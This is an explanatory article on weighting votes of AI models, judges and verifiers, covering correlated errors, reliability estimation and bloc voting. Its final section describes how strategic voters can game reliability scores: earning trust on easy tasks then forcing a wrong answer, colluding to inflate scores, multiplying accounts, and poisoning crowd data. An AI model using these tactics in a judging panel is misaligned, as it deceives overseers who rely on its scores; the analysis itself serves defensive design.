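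Ai and colleagues prove that if models err independently and none is worse than chance, the correct answer's average lead is at least as large under their rule as under equal voting. A larger average lead does not guarantee more correct decisions, since a rule can widen the lead on easy questions without getting any more questions right. The gain in average lead also shrinks as the number of options grows.

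If no model is worse than chance, the formula gives every model a weight between 1 and 2, so one model can never outvote three. In a panel of four with two options, the rule can therefore only break ties, and in a panel of three it makes the same decisions as an equal vote. Log-odds weights, by contrast, can let one excellent model overrule three mediocre ones.

To get log-odds weights without an answer key, Ai and colleagues estimate each model's accuracy in two ways. One finds the accuracies that best explain how often each pair of models agrees. The other treats the answers chosen by inverse surprising popularity as the answer key. Both methods gave the same results for the main panel of GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4.

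| Task | Options | Equal votes | Inverse surprising popularity | Estimated log-odds weights | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking the better of two AI answers (UltraFeedback) | 2 | 72.21% | 73.26% | 73.66% | 73.14% |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 4 | 89.32% | 90.01% | 90.37% | 91.02% |
| Predicting who will listen to a health message (ARMMAN) | 2 | 85.24% | 85.78% | 85.78% | 85.32% |

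These gains over equal voting are 0.5 to 1.5 points, far smaller than the gains with the nine small models. The two strongest models were within two points of each other on every task, so there was less difference in skill to exploit. On the two-option tasks, nearly all the gain from inverse surprising popularity must have come from breaking ties, which a panel with an odd number of models would not have had.

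Ai and colleagues also tried 16 panels on each task, mixing stronger and weaker models. Each of the three methods beat equal voting in at least 46 of the 48 cases. The largest gain was 14.2 points, on the health task, where fitting the pairwise agreement rates gave 84.3% and equal voting gave 70.1%. But the other way of estimating accuracies gave only 68.5% for that panel. Four panels that included Phi-4 and the weak GPT-3.5 all scored 84.3% with the fitting method, which suggests that it was just reproducing Phi-4's answers. That worked well here, but an operator without an answer key could not have known which of the two estimates to trust.

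On the multiple-choice questions that Rozza and colleagues used, weighting votes by the same two estimates gave 71.3% and 71.6% accuracy, compared with 62.3% for equal voting. The estimates ranked the nine models almost perfectly but were too high for every model, by an average of 14 and 10 points. A good ranking can therefore produce useful weights even when the accuracy estimates are too high.

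A further theorem shows that weighting models by ability can be optimal even when they tend to fail on the same hard questions. It assumes that each model's log-odds of being right equal its ability multiplied by how easy the question is. The result holds for any mix of difficulties, but it also assumes that no model does worse than chance on any question, so it does not cover misleading ones. On 13,886 MMLU questions where at least two of the four main models chose the same wrong option, the estimated log-odds weights raised accuracy from 17.2% to 24.8%.

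### Panels of AI judges

Developers use AI judges to compare models, check outputs and label training data. Kohli also tested whether weighting the votes improves the panel of nine judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o.

| Task | Equal votes | Weighted by accuracy | Dawid-Skene | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation between two sentences (MNLI) | 72.0% | 72.2% | 70.7% | 71.8% |
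| The same task, other sentences (SNLI) | 77.7% | 77.7% | 77.6% | 84.2% |
| Picking the likelier explanation (AlphaNLI) | 88.7% | 88.7% | 89.5% | 91.2% |
| Picking the better AI answer (RewardBench) | 92.7% | 92.7% | 92.7% | 95.5% |

Kohli concludes that no weighting scheme can make up for judges that share errors. The table is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the accuracy weights were nearly equal. On MNLI, the judges' accuracies ranged only from 64% to 72%. Even with log-odds weights, the five weakest judges would outweigh the four strongest by 6.77 to 6.08, so weighting could have changed only the tied votes, which made up 11 of the 1,000 items.

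Giving all the weight to the best judge would have gained 2.5 to 6.5 points on the other three tasks. Finding that judge requires known answers, but so did calculating the accuracy weights. If judges share errors, the log-odds formula can spread weight over a group when one member should decide.

Weights seem more useful when a panel has little data. In *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026), 18 AI judges compared the answers of 45 models. Rankings that gave unreliable judges less weight were more precise than unweighted ones, and the difference was largest with few judges or few comparisons. Weighting also helps human crowds more when each task has only a few answers.

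Some newer panels weight judges in more detail. A method in *Who can we trust?* (2026) lets judges report probabilities and learns how far to trust each judge's numbers. One trust setting per judge was often enough, even when the judges rated several qualities. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) predicts each judge's reliability on each text, then averages the scores of the judges predicted to be most reliable. This could help if judges specialise, but each prediction is another estimate that can be wrong.

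### Combining weak verifiers

The largest reported gains come from verifiers, models that check whether an answer is right. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.3 70B write 100 answers to each question and up to 33 verifiers score every answer. Their system, Weaver, discards the least useful verifiers, turns the remaining scores into yes-or-no votes and estimates each verifier's error rates from how the votes agree. It then picks the answer most likely to be correct.

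| Way of choosing one answer | Average accuracy on four benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Take the first answer | 68.4% |
| Take the most common of 100 answers | 72.2% |
| Average the scores of ten leading verifiers | 69.1% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Perfect choice among the 100 answers | 91.9% |

The 15.5-point lead over the most common answer reflects the use of verifiers as well as the weights, because choosing the most common answer uses no verifiers. The comparison with averaged scores is a closer test of the weights, but Weaver also had more verifiers and processed their scores differently. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues gave both methods the same verifiers, Weaver beat plain averaging by 2.4 to 10.1 points. That gain is still substantial, and it fits the wide range of skill among the verifiers, whose individual success rates differed by up to 37.5 points.

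Weaver uses labels for about 1% of the questions to estimate how often the generated answers are correct. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also describe sorting questions into difficulty groups by their ratio of correct to incorrect answers, which requires knowing which answers are correct. If the 87.7% depends on that sorting, it overstates what the system could do on new questions.

A small answer key was not enough to learn the weights directly. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues fitted weights to 1% of the answers instead of all, accuracy fell by 20.1% on average. Estimating reliability from agreement is attractive here because each unlabelled answer still has up to 33 votes to compare.

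### Weighting the votes of a single model

If one model casts all the votes, they can be weighted by track record only if they differ in some known way. *Vector Prism* (Yun and Choo, 2025) made the votes differ by showing GPT-5-nano the same part of a drawing in several ways, such as enlarged, outlined or alone on a blank background. The model named the part each time, and the system gave more weight to the kinds of view whose answers agreed best with those from the other views.

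Yun and Choo measured the result with an index of how tightly parts with the same name cluster together, where lower is better. The index was 12.6 with equal votes and 0.82 with weights. Parts that look alike can still share a wrong name, so the gap can't be converted into a gain in accuracy.

A system can also give more weight to answers the model is more confident in. Ai and colleagues cite two earlier works, *ReConcile* (2023) and *Deep Think with Confidence* (2025), as showing significant gains from this. Counting shares in the test of nine small models has a similar effect, because a model that divides its samples among several answers puts less weight behind each one. Doing so raised the equally weighted vote by 8 points. The web agents described earlier gained only about one point from confidence weights, perhaps because their votes were repeated samples from one model, so an equal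 vote already reflected how divided the model was.

A system can also score each answer with a reward model, which is trained to rate quality. Reward-weighted voting multiplies each answer's share of the samples by an increasing function of its reward. Di, Ji and colleagues (2025) prove in *Best-of-Majority* that this method can keep failing no matter how many samples the system draws, even if every reward is exactly right.

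Suppose 10% of samples give the correct answer, which has a reward of 1, and 40% give the same flawed answer, which has a reward of 0.5. If each vote is weighted by its reward, the correct answer gets 0.1 × 1 = 0.10 and the flawed one gets 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20. Drawing more samples brings the shares closer to these percentages, so the flawed answer wins more reliably. Choosing the answer with the highest reward would be right as soon as one sample was correct.

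The theorem covers the worst case and depends on flawed answers earning partial credit. If every wrong answer had a reward and weight of exactly 0, one correct sample would be enough to win. But real reward models are not exact, and choosing the answer with the highest reward has the opposite weakness, because more samples make it more likely that a bad answer gets an undeservedly high score.

Di and colleagues therefore use frequency as a filter instead of a multiplier. Their method drops answers that appear too rarely, then picks the remaining answer with the highest reward. On 500 mathematics problems, it solved between 86.0% and 87.4%, depending on the cut-off. Always picking the most common answer solved 86.4%, and always picking the answer with the highest reward solved 83.6%. The theorem shows that reward-weighted voting can fail, but they did not test it in these experiments, so the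 results don't show how often it does.

### From small models to stronger ones

Most of these tests used models well behind the 2026 frontier. The largest of the nine small models has 3 billion parameters, the strongest model in Ai and colleagues' main panel was a 2024 version of GPT-4o, and the strongest judges in Kohli's panel date from 2025. The gains in these tests are therefore a poor guide to how much weighting would help with current frontier models.

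Weighting should help more when the AI models differ more in skill, since this follows from the arithmetic of voting and also holds in human crowds. A panel of the leading model from each company would probably gain little from weights if the models were about equally good at the task. A panel of one frontier model and several weaker ones could gain a lot over equal voting, but mostly because the frontier model's vote would determine the result.

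High accuracy also leaves less to gain from weighting. If three independent models are right 99%, 90% and 90% of the time on two-option questions, an equal vote is right 98.8% of the time, and the best weighted vote, which follows the first model alone, is right 99.0% of the time. The accuracy of stronger models can differ more on tasks that are still hard for them, but a reliable answer key is often hardest to get for those tasks.

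How often votes share errors may also change. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), the correlation between errors in repeated votes by one judge was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models but 0.66 to 0.71 for the stronger MiniMax models. Weights that worked for one generation of models would need retesting on the next, even if the new models ranked in the same order.

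## What do shared errors do to reliability scores?

Voters who share errors agree with one another even when they are wrong, so scores based on agreement rate them too highly. Scores from an answer key are accurate for each voter, but a weighted vote that uses them can still count a shared mistake several times. AI models share errors often enough for both problems to matter.

### How often AI models make the same mistake

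*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On the Helm leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if models picked wrong answers at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, where most questions have ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

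With accuracy held constant, models from the same company gave the same wrong answer more often, by 2.2 percentage points on Helm and 6.6 on Hugging Face. On Helm, accuracy mattered more than company. Kim and colleagues' estimates imply that two models of average accuracy from different companies give the same wrong answer to 60% of the questions they both miss, and that the figure rises to about 74% if each model is one standard deviation more accurate.

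Errors in the answer key could explain part of the link between accuracy and shared errors. If the key is wrong, two accurate models will agree on the right answer and both be marked wrong. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) found a similar effect in a set of estimation problems, where implausible reference answers caused part of the apparent correlation between models.

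Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much two models agree beyond what their accuracy would produce:

$$\kappa=\frac{\text{observed agreement}-\text{chance agreement}}{1-\text{chance agreement}}$$

On four-option questions, two independent models that are each right 70% of the time agree on 52% of answers, since both are right on 49% and pick the same wrong option on 3%. If they agree on 76% instead, that is 24 points above the expected 52%, out of a possible 48, so κ is 0.24/0.48 = 0.5. The full measure also uses the probabilities the models give each option. Across 130 openly released models, κ between models from different developers rose with accuracy, and question difficulty explained little of the rise. Those models date from early 2025 or before, so they are weak evidence about frontier models in 2026.

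Newer models share errors too. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, on 305 four-option questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. An equally weighted majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. If the 15 models had been just as accurate but erred independently, their majority would have been right about 98% of the time.

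At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but at least one of 15 random guessers would be right on 98.7% of four-option questions. The figure is therefore not evidence that the models knew the answers, though Manrique and colleagues take it to mean that the group collectively knew them and that no voting rule could recover them without an answer key. They also tested only an unweighted majority vote, so their results don't show how well a weighted vote would have done.

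### The effective number of votes

Suppose each of *n* voters is right with probability *p*, and the correlation between any two voters' errors is *r*. The share of voters who are right then has variance

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\Big[n\,p(1-p)+n(n-1)\,r\,p(1-p)\Big]=\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\Big[1+(n-1)r\Big]$$

With *m* independent voters, the variance would be *p*(1 − *p*)/*m*. Setting the two equal and solving for *m* gives the **effective number of votes**:

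$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

Fifteen voters with a correlation *r* of 0.5 have 15/8, or about 1.9, effective votes. The number stays below 1/*r*, which is 2 here, however many voters join. The formula comes from Leslie Kish's work on survey sampling in the 1960s. When *r* is about 0.44, nine voters have two effective votes, the number in the title of Kohli's study of AI judges.

A low effective number does not always mean low accuracy, because shared errors set a ceiling on an equal vote's accuracy only if there are tasks that most voters get wrong. Suppose every voter is right 99% of the time on half the tasks and 55% of the time on the other half. The difference in difficulty alone produces a correlation of 0.27, so the group can never have more than 3.7 effective votes. A large enough group would still almost always be right, because most of its members would be right on both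 kinds of task. In the earlier example with misleading tasks, where each voter is right only 10% of the time, the correlation is 0.57 and accuracy never passes 75%.

Fortuna and Bertalanič prove a limit on what voting can gain when all the votes are samples from one model. With two options and any number of samples, accuracy can change by at most

$$2p(1-p)(1-r)$$

With *p* = 0.7 and *r* = 0.57, as in the misleading-task example, this allows a gain of up to 18 points, but the actual gain is 5. In tests of 13 models on school mathematics, the chance that at least one sample was right rose from 34.3% with one sample to 54.4% with 30, but taking the most common answer barely improved accuracy.

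### Three copies and two independent voters

Suppose five voters choose between two options that are equally likely to be right. Three of the voters are copies of one model that is right 60% of the time, and the other two are independent voters who are each right 80% of the time. Under equal voting, the copies always win, so the group is right 60% of the time.

Label-free estimation doesn't help. Take two of the copies and one independent voter. The copies always agree, so their agreement score is 1. Each copy's score with the independent voter is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. The three-voter formula then gives

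$$(2p_{\text{copy}}-1)^2=\frac{1\times0.12}{0.12}=1,\qquad (2p_{\text{indep}}-1)^2=\frac{0.12\times0.12}{1}=0.0144$$

The copies therefore get a perfect reliability score, while the independent voter gets 56%, which is how often that voter agrees with the copies. A vote weighted by these scores always follows the copies and is right 60% of the time. With all five voters, the Dawid-Skene method gets stuck at the same scores because it starts from the majority vote, which the copies always win.

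The same thing happens when the errors are only partly shared. The table shows the estimates for two voters who are right 60% of the time and an independent voter who is right 80% of the time.

| Correlation between the two 60% voters' errors | Their estimated reliability | Estimate for the 80% voter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 80% |
| 0.1 | 68% | 66% |
| 0.5 | 86% | 58% |
| 1 | 100% | 56% |

A correlation of 0.1 is enough to rank the weaker voters above the stronger one. The ranking can go wrong when some voters share more errors than others. If all three shared errors to a similar degree, all the scores would rise, but the ranking might stay correct. This may be why the agreement-based estimates for nine small language models, described earlier, were too high but ranked the models almost perfectly.

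Using an AI judge as the answer key causes a similar problem, because the judge marks wrong answers as right when it would have given them itself. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark the answers of 39 models without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers as right and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). After adjusting for accuracy, Goel and colleagues still found that all nine judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them.

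In the five-voter example, the votes alone give reason to doubt the reliability scores. If the two independent voters really were right 56% of the time and erred independently, they would agree on 51% of tasks, but they agree on 68%. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) recommends looking for this kind of unexplained agreement before trusting a model that assumes independence.

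But unexplained agreement does not show which voters share errors. The votes would look the same if the three copies were always right and the other two voters made many of the same mistakes. One gold task that the copies get wrong would rule this out, and the copies would have a 99% chance of getting at least one of ten gold tasks wrong.

Weights from known answers work well in this example. Each copy gets a weight of 0.405 and each independent voter 1.386. When the independent voters agree, they outvote the copies by 2.773 to 1.216, and when they disagree, the copies decide. The group is then right with probability

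$$0.8^2+(2\times0.8\times0.2)\times0.6=0.832$$

No other rule does better with these voters. But the weights work only because the copies' weight, even when counted three times, is too small to outvote the other two.

Suppose there are five copies that are right 70% of the time and one independent voter who is right 80% of the time. The copies have a total weight of 4.24, and the independent voter has 1.39. The weighted vote therefore always follows the copies and is right 70% of the time, although following the independent voter would give 80%. Even two copies would outvote the independent voter. The reliability scores are already exactly right, so a longer track record would not help.

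### One vote per bloc

The simplest remedy is to count a **bloc**, a group of voters whose inputs largely repeat one another, as one voter. In the first example, this leaves three voters with reliabilities of 60%, 80% and 80%, and even an equal vote among them is right 83.2% of the time. Label-free estimation also works again because these three voters are independent. In the second example, the log-odds-weighted vote now matches the 80% voter's.

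Shapley and Grofman describe a general version in which a group finds the best voting rule within each bloc, measures how often the bloc's decision is right, and weights the bloc by the log-odds of its being right. They expect this to be close to optimal if the links between blocs are weak.

In their own example, voting by bloc helps for a different reason. Nine voters live in three districts of three. In each district, one voter is certain to be wrong, though nobody knows which, and the other two are each independently right 90% of the time. The average voter is right 60% of the time. A majority of all nine is right 88.6% of the time, while a majority of the three districts' decisions is right 90.5% of the time.

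Unlike copies, these voters make negatively correlated errors within a district. A district's majority is right 81% of the time, compared with 64.8% for three independent 60% voters. Shapley and Grofman get 91.4% by also reversing any unanimous district's decision, which must be wrong. The example supports voting by bloc, but keeping only one voter per district would lose most of the benefit.

Bugaud (2026), in *Hidden Clones*, tested bloc voting on 17 models from eight families that answer questions about images. Five of the models were from the Qwen2.5-VL family. On the VQAv2 benchmark, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.67 within a family and 0.53 across families. Bugaud estimates from the whole table of correlations that the 17 models act like about 2.9 independent voters, while the formula above gives about 1.7.

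| Rule | VQAv2 | TextVQA | GQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 86.29% | 82.88% | 64.25% |
| Uniform majority | 86.25% | 85.67% | 63.72% |
| Log-odds weights | 86.70% | 85.87% | 64.02% |
| One weighted vote per family | 86.57% | 85.27% | 64.18% |
| Smaller weights for large families | 86.87% | 86.07% | 64.33% |
| Trained answer scorer | 87.38% | 86.48% | 66.47% |

Giving each family one vote did worse than ordinary log-odds weights on two of the three benchmarks. On VQAv2, it correctly answered 26% of the questions that the best model got right but the majority got wrong. Those were only 2.5% of all questions, so this added about 0.65 points to overall accuracy. Its accuracy fell by 1.5 points on the 48% of questions where the models disagreed but both the best model and the majority were right, which subtracted about 0.7 points overall. On TextVQA, which requires reading text in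 images, the largest family was also one of the best, so limiting it to one vote removed useful influence.

A milder correction improved on log-odds weights on all three benchmarks, but only by 0.17 to 0.31 points. It divides each model's weight by its family's size to the power 0.4 and multiplies the result by the accuracy of the family's best member. Together, the five Qwen2.5-VL models have about as much weight as 2.6 separate models, instead of five or one. Bugaud calculated the weights from accuracy on the same questions used for testing.

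The trained scorer gained more, 0.61 to 2.45 points. It scores each candidate answer using the number of models and families that support it, the accuracy of those models, and features of the answer, such as length. It needs known answers for training, and its gains don't come only from correcting for shared errors.

Family voting gained so little partly because the families also shared many errors with one another. Even with one vote per family, eight votes with a correlation of 0.53 would amount to just 1.7 effective votes. Shapley and Grofman's method assumes much weaker correlations between blocs.

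It can also be unclear which models form a bloc. In the Colombian law test, models of similar accuracy gave the most similar answers, and Claude Opus 4.5 grouped with Gemini 3.1 Pro rather than with Claude Sonnet 4.5. But that comparison included correct answers, which make accurate models look alike. Two models that are each 90% accurate must agree on at least 80% of answers, while a 90% model and a 58% model can agree on at most 68%. Blocs should therefore be identified by shared errors, and a company name is only a rough guide to those.

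### Modelling the shared errors

Balasubramanian and colleagues use **Ising models**, which physicists developed to describe magnets, to estimate how strongly each pair of judges tends to vote together. Let *Jⱼ* be 1 if judge *j* votes "yes" and 0 if the judge votes "no", and let *y* be the true answer. The probability of a pattern of votes is proportional to

$$\exp\Big(\sum_j h_j^{(y)}J_j+\sum_{j<k}W_{jk}^{(y)}J_jJ_k\Big)$$

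Each *h* sets how readily a judge votes "yes", and each *W*, called a coupling, sets how strongly two judges tend to vote "yes" together. If every coupling is 0, the judges err independently and the best rule is the usual log-odds vote.

If the couplings are the same whether the true answer is "yes" or "no", they cancel when we use Bayes' theorem to compare the two answers. The best rule is then still a weighted vote, but its weights account for shared errors. If the couplings depend on the true answer, agreement between judges is also evidence, and the best rule adds a term for each pair of judges.

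An extreme case shows how much information a log-odds vote can miss. Suppose each judge votes "yes" half the time, whatever the true answer. If the answer is "yes", a large majority always votes together, but is equally likely to vote "yes" or "no". If the answer is "no", the votes split about evenly. Each judge is right half the time, so the log-odds weights are all zero. But the size of the majority reveals the answer, almost perfectly if there are many judges. Balasubramanian and colleagues also prove that, even when every judge is better than chance, a rule that assumes independence can keep making errors no matter how many judges are added, while the best rule's error falls to zero.

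The method was tested with six AI judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, on three yes-or-no tasks. Every method that estimated weights or couplings did so from unlabelled votes.

| Task | Uniform majority | Weighted majority | Ising, same couplings for both answers | Ising, separate couplings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a passage answer a question? | 80% | 82% | 88% | 90% |
| Is a comment toxic? | 69% | 72% | 77% | 79% |
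| Is a summary correct? | 60% | 61% | 64% | 68% |

Weights that assumed independence gained 1 to 3 points over the uniform majority, and the full Ising model gained 8 to 10. These are large gains for a method that needs no answer key, but the main results don't compare the panel with its best single judge, so they don't show whether adding the other judges helped. The method also needs more data as the panel grows, because it has to estimate more *h* and *W* values, 42 for six judges and 240 for 15. Balasubramanian and colleagues used between 1,000 and 3,000 unlabelled items per task.

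Rozza and colleagues found the opposite with nine small language models. Extending their method to account for shared errors slightly lowered its accuracy, even though the models do share errors. The extension gives each question a hidden "lure", a wrong answer that may attract several models at once, and estimates how susceptible each model is to it. They tried lures that affected only models with the same training lineage and lures that could affect the whole panel.

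The makeup of the panel may be the cause. Six of the nine models, including the most accurate one, were Qwen models, so discounting agreement among them could also have discounted good answers. Or the extra parameters may have made the estimates less stable. Either way, modelling shared errors may not help even when they are found, so an operator should compare the two versions on gold tasks before switching.

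### Choosing models for the information they add

An operator can also reduce shared errors by choosing a different panel. If errors are independent, the best panel of a given size contains the most accurate models. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026) prove this in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* and propose another method for models that share errors. It starts with the most informative model, then repeatedly adds the one whose votes most reduce the remaining uncertainty about the right answer. This requires questions with known answers, and in their tests they used 80% of the questions to choose the panel.

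One study turned medical exam questions into true-or-false statements and chose panels from 12 models. The five most accurate models, voting together, had an error rate of 17.0%, about the same as the best model alone. The five chosen for information had an error rate of 16.3%. On general exam questions, panels of six had error rates of 14.1% when chosen for information and 14.9% when chosen for accuracy.

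On the medical questions, the first four models chosen by accuracy were all from OpenAI. The information method chose two OpenAI models and one each from Qwen, Kimi and Gemini, all at least 72.9% accurate. A third method penalized similarity between models' answers more heavily and did worse, with an error rate of about 17.3%. The penalty led it to add GPT-4.1-nano, which was right only 66.8% of the time.

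Turkmen and colleagues also calculate how much error would remain in an unlimited panel if all the models were equally accurate and equally correlated. They assume that a common hidden factor, such as a question's difficulty, affects every model. If *a* is each model's accuracy and *ρ* is the correlation between the hidden scores that determine whether each model errs, the remaining error is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-a)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

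where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 80% accuracy and a *ρ* of 0.55, the average on the medical questions, about 13% of answers would still be wrong. No voting rule can remove this error, because it is already the error of the best rule for those votes.

Going beyond that limit requires information that the votes don't contain, such as the reasoning behind them. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, find the steps where the models' arguments diverge and have another model choose between the competing steps. In tests on models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, this was 3.2 points more accurate than a majority vote, averaged over four benchmarks and four ways of organizing the agents. An ordinary AI judge did about as well as the majority, so the gain did not come simply from adding another model,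 though the special training of the model that made the choices may have contributed.

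## Can a strategic voter exploit its reliability score?

A voter can exploit a reliability score by earning trust on unimportant tasks and then using the extra weight to push through a wrong decision. Equal voting has no score to manipulate, but it is more exposed to anyone who can create extra voters. A **strategic voter** votes to affect the outcome or their own score, not only to report what they believe. Some want the group to be wrong, but even a voter who wants it to be right can have a reason to vote against their own judgment.

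### When every voter wants the right answer

A vote matters only when it changes the result, so a voter who wants the group to be right should consider what the others must have seen for its vote to be decisive. Suppose three operators vote on whether to shut down a machine that has a 50% chance of being faulty. Each operator is right 70% of the time, and the machine stops only if all three vote "fault".

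An operator who sees no fault can change the decision only if the other two both vote "fault". If those two votes are honest, two of the three judgments favour a fault, so a fault is 70% likely and the operator should vote "fault" too. The group is right 65.8% of the time when all three vote honestly and 70% of the time when one of them always votes "fault". But if all three reason this way, the machine always stops and the group is right only half the time. The unanimity rule for criminal juries, which Feddersen and Pesendorfer analysed in 1998, creates a similar incentive to vote "guilty".

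Under a simple majority, the incentive disappears. An operator's vote changes the result only when the other two disagree, so each does best by following its own judgment. The group is then right 78.4% of the time.

Austen-Smith and Banks (1996) proved that equally skilled voters have no reason to misreport if and only if the voting rule is the best one for honest votes. *Which Voting Rules Elicit Informative Voting?* (Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich, 2002) shows that when skills differ, the best weighted rule still makes honest voting rational, but the best rule that counts all votes equally may not.

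Under the most accurate weighted rule, no voter can make the group more accurate by reversing some of their own votes. If one could, a designer could build the same reversals into the rule and make it more accurate with honest votes, so the original rule would not have been the best. McLennan made a more general version of this argument in 1998.

Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich give an example with equal votes in which an expert is always right and a colleague is almost always right. One option is slightly more likely to be correct, and it wins ties. With honest votes, the group errs when the less likely option is correct and the colleague votes against it. The colleague can prevent this by always voting for the less likely option, because the expert's vote then decides every case. A weighted rule that follows the expert gives the colleague no reason to do this.

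Even when voters differ in skill, no single voter can help the group by misreporting if the two options are equally likely and equally important, and the voters and the rule treat them alike. This holds even under a poor rule. Two voters acting together can sometimes help. With one perfect voter and two who are right 60% of the time, an honest equal vote is right 84% of the time. If the weaker two agree that one will always vote "yes" and the other "no", their votes cancel out and the perfect voter decides, so the group is always right.

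The guarantee for weighted votes assumes that the weights match the voters' true reliabilities. If the scores are wrong and one option is more likely than the other, honest voting may again be a mistake.

### How voters with other aims can use their scores

A voter can build up weight by answering easy tasks honestly, then use it to force a wrong answer on a later task. Suppose a voter has been right on 95 of 100 easy tasks, which gives them a log-odds weight of 2.94. Three other voters who are each right 70% of the time have a combined weight of 2.54, so the first voter can decide the next task alone. If they deliberately choose the wrong option, the group is certain to be wrong. With equal votes and ties broken at random, the group would still be right 56% of the time.

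One wrong answer barely changes such a record. Even if the system learns the right answer after every task, the voter can impose a wrong answer three times before the other three voters can outvote them. The guarantees for the weighted majority algorithm and Hedge don't prevent this either, because a mistake on a vital task counts the same as one on a trivial task unless the operator sets larger losses for important tasks.

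If scores measure agreement with other players, a player who is 90% sure that ducking is right but expects everyone else to jump protects their score by jumping. Legion's workers copied the crowd this way when they could see its choice.

Scoring voters on questions with known answers can still reward safe guesses. In the product-matching data, a worker who always answered "different" would be right about 88% of the time and get a weight of 1.99, more than the combined weight of two voters who are each right 70% of the time. Estimating separate error rates for matches and non-matches fixes this. Because the worker says "different" whatever the truth is, the vote provides no evidence and gets no weight. Equal voting wouldn't give the worker extra weight for safe answers, but would still count each one as a full vote.

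Voters can raise each other's reliability scores by colluding to give the same answers. Suppose two colluders toss one coin for each task and both report the result, while three honest voters are each right 70% of the time. The Dawid-Skene method first estimates the colluders' accuracy at 81.5% and the honest voters' at 68.5%. In later rounds, the colluders' estimates climb towards 100% and the honest voters' fall towards 50%, so the coin toss determines the group's answer. An equal vote among the five would be right 65.8% of the time. Gold tasks would show that the colluders are guessing, and giving them no weight would make the group right 78.4% of the time.

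A voter can gain influence by opening more accounts. If two voters who are each right 70% of the time agree, they should outvote one who is right 80% of the time, by a weight of 1.69 to 1.39. But if the 80% voter submits the same answers through three accounts, each account earns a weight of 1.39, and together they outvote four 70% voters. With equal votes, three accounts can outvote two people but not four.

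Accounts with no record are a bigger problem for equal voting, which gives each of them a full vote from the start. A weighted system can withhold weight from a new account until it has answered enough gold tasks, so each extra account takes more work to use.

If a system reverses votes from usually wrong voters, a voter can deliberately get 90 of 100 unimportant tasks wrong to get a weight of −2.20. They then vote for the right answer on the task they care about, and the system counts that vote as 2.20 against it. Two honest voters who are each right 70% of the time add only 1.69 in its favour, so the wrong answer wins.

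Bai and colleagues argue for ignoring voters who are right less than half the time, and Ai and colleagues similarly suggest leaving out language models that do worse than random guessing. Another option is to reverse these voters' votes, counting each one for the opposite answer. That suits a player who has mixed up two keys, but it is dangerous with a player who knows the rule. Such a player could vote wrongly on purpose to earn a low score, then vote for the right answer so that the reversed vote counts against it. With equal votes, a vote for the right answer always helps that answer.

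### Tests with poisoned crowd data

In a **data poisoning** attack, some workers deliberately submit false answers. *Crowdsourcing Under Data Poisoning Attacks* (Tahmasebian, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) added simulated attackers to the product-matching and tweet data described earlier, and compared the uniform majority with seven other methods, including Dawid-Skene.

Dawid-Skene did better than equal voting against attackers who were wrong on every task. On product matching, which had three answers per item, it scored 42.9 on a summary of accuracy across attacker shares from zero to half of all workers, while equal voting scored 34.8. On the tweets, which had 20 answers each, the scores were 34.0 and 32.9. But once attackers made up 40% to 50% of workers, the accuracy of Dawid-Skene and similar methods fell to about zero, probably because the methods then rated the attackers as the reliable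 group.

The result changed when the attackers answered most tasks honestly and lied only on a chosen fifth of the product pairs or a tenth of the tweets. Adding more of these attackers lowered accuracy on the chosen tasks, most of all for Dawid-Skene and a related method called BCC. It also raised overall accuracy, because the attackers' honest answers helped, so an operator who watched only that measure would have seen an improvement.

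Lying on more tasks made the attackers easier to detect, and once they targeted more than a certain share of tasks, the accuracy of Dawid-Skene and BCC rose again. The simulated attackers may also have looked unusually reliable, since they were always right on the tasks they didn't target, while the real workers were about 79% reliable on average. The most robust method across the tests was a neural network that does not calculate an explicit score for each worker.

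Miao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Attack under Disguise*, designed an attack against Dawid-Skene. Their attackers agree with the honest workers on tasks where the result is hard to change and lie where the vote is close. The attack maximizes the number of changed results plus the attackers' estimated reliability.

On the smile photographs, adding two attackers who each labelled 250 images to 64 real workers changed more than 10% of the results. When attackers made up 27% of the workforce, nearly half the results changed. Attackers who answered at random or always disagreed with the estimated truth had little effect. On the tweets, the disguised attack changed at most about 2% of the results.

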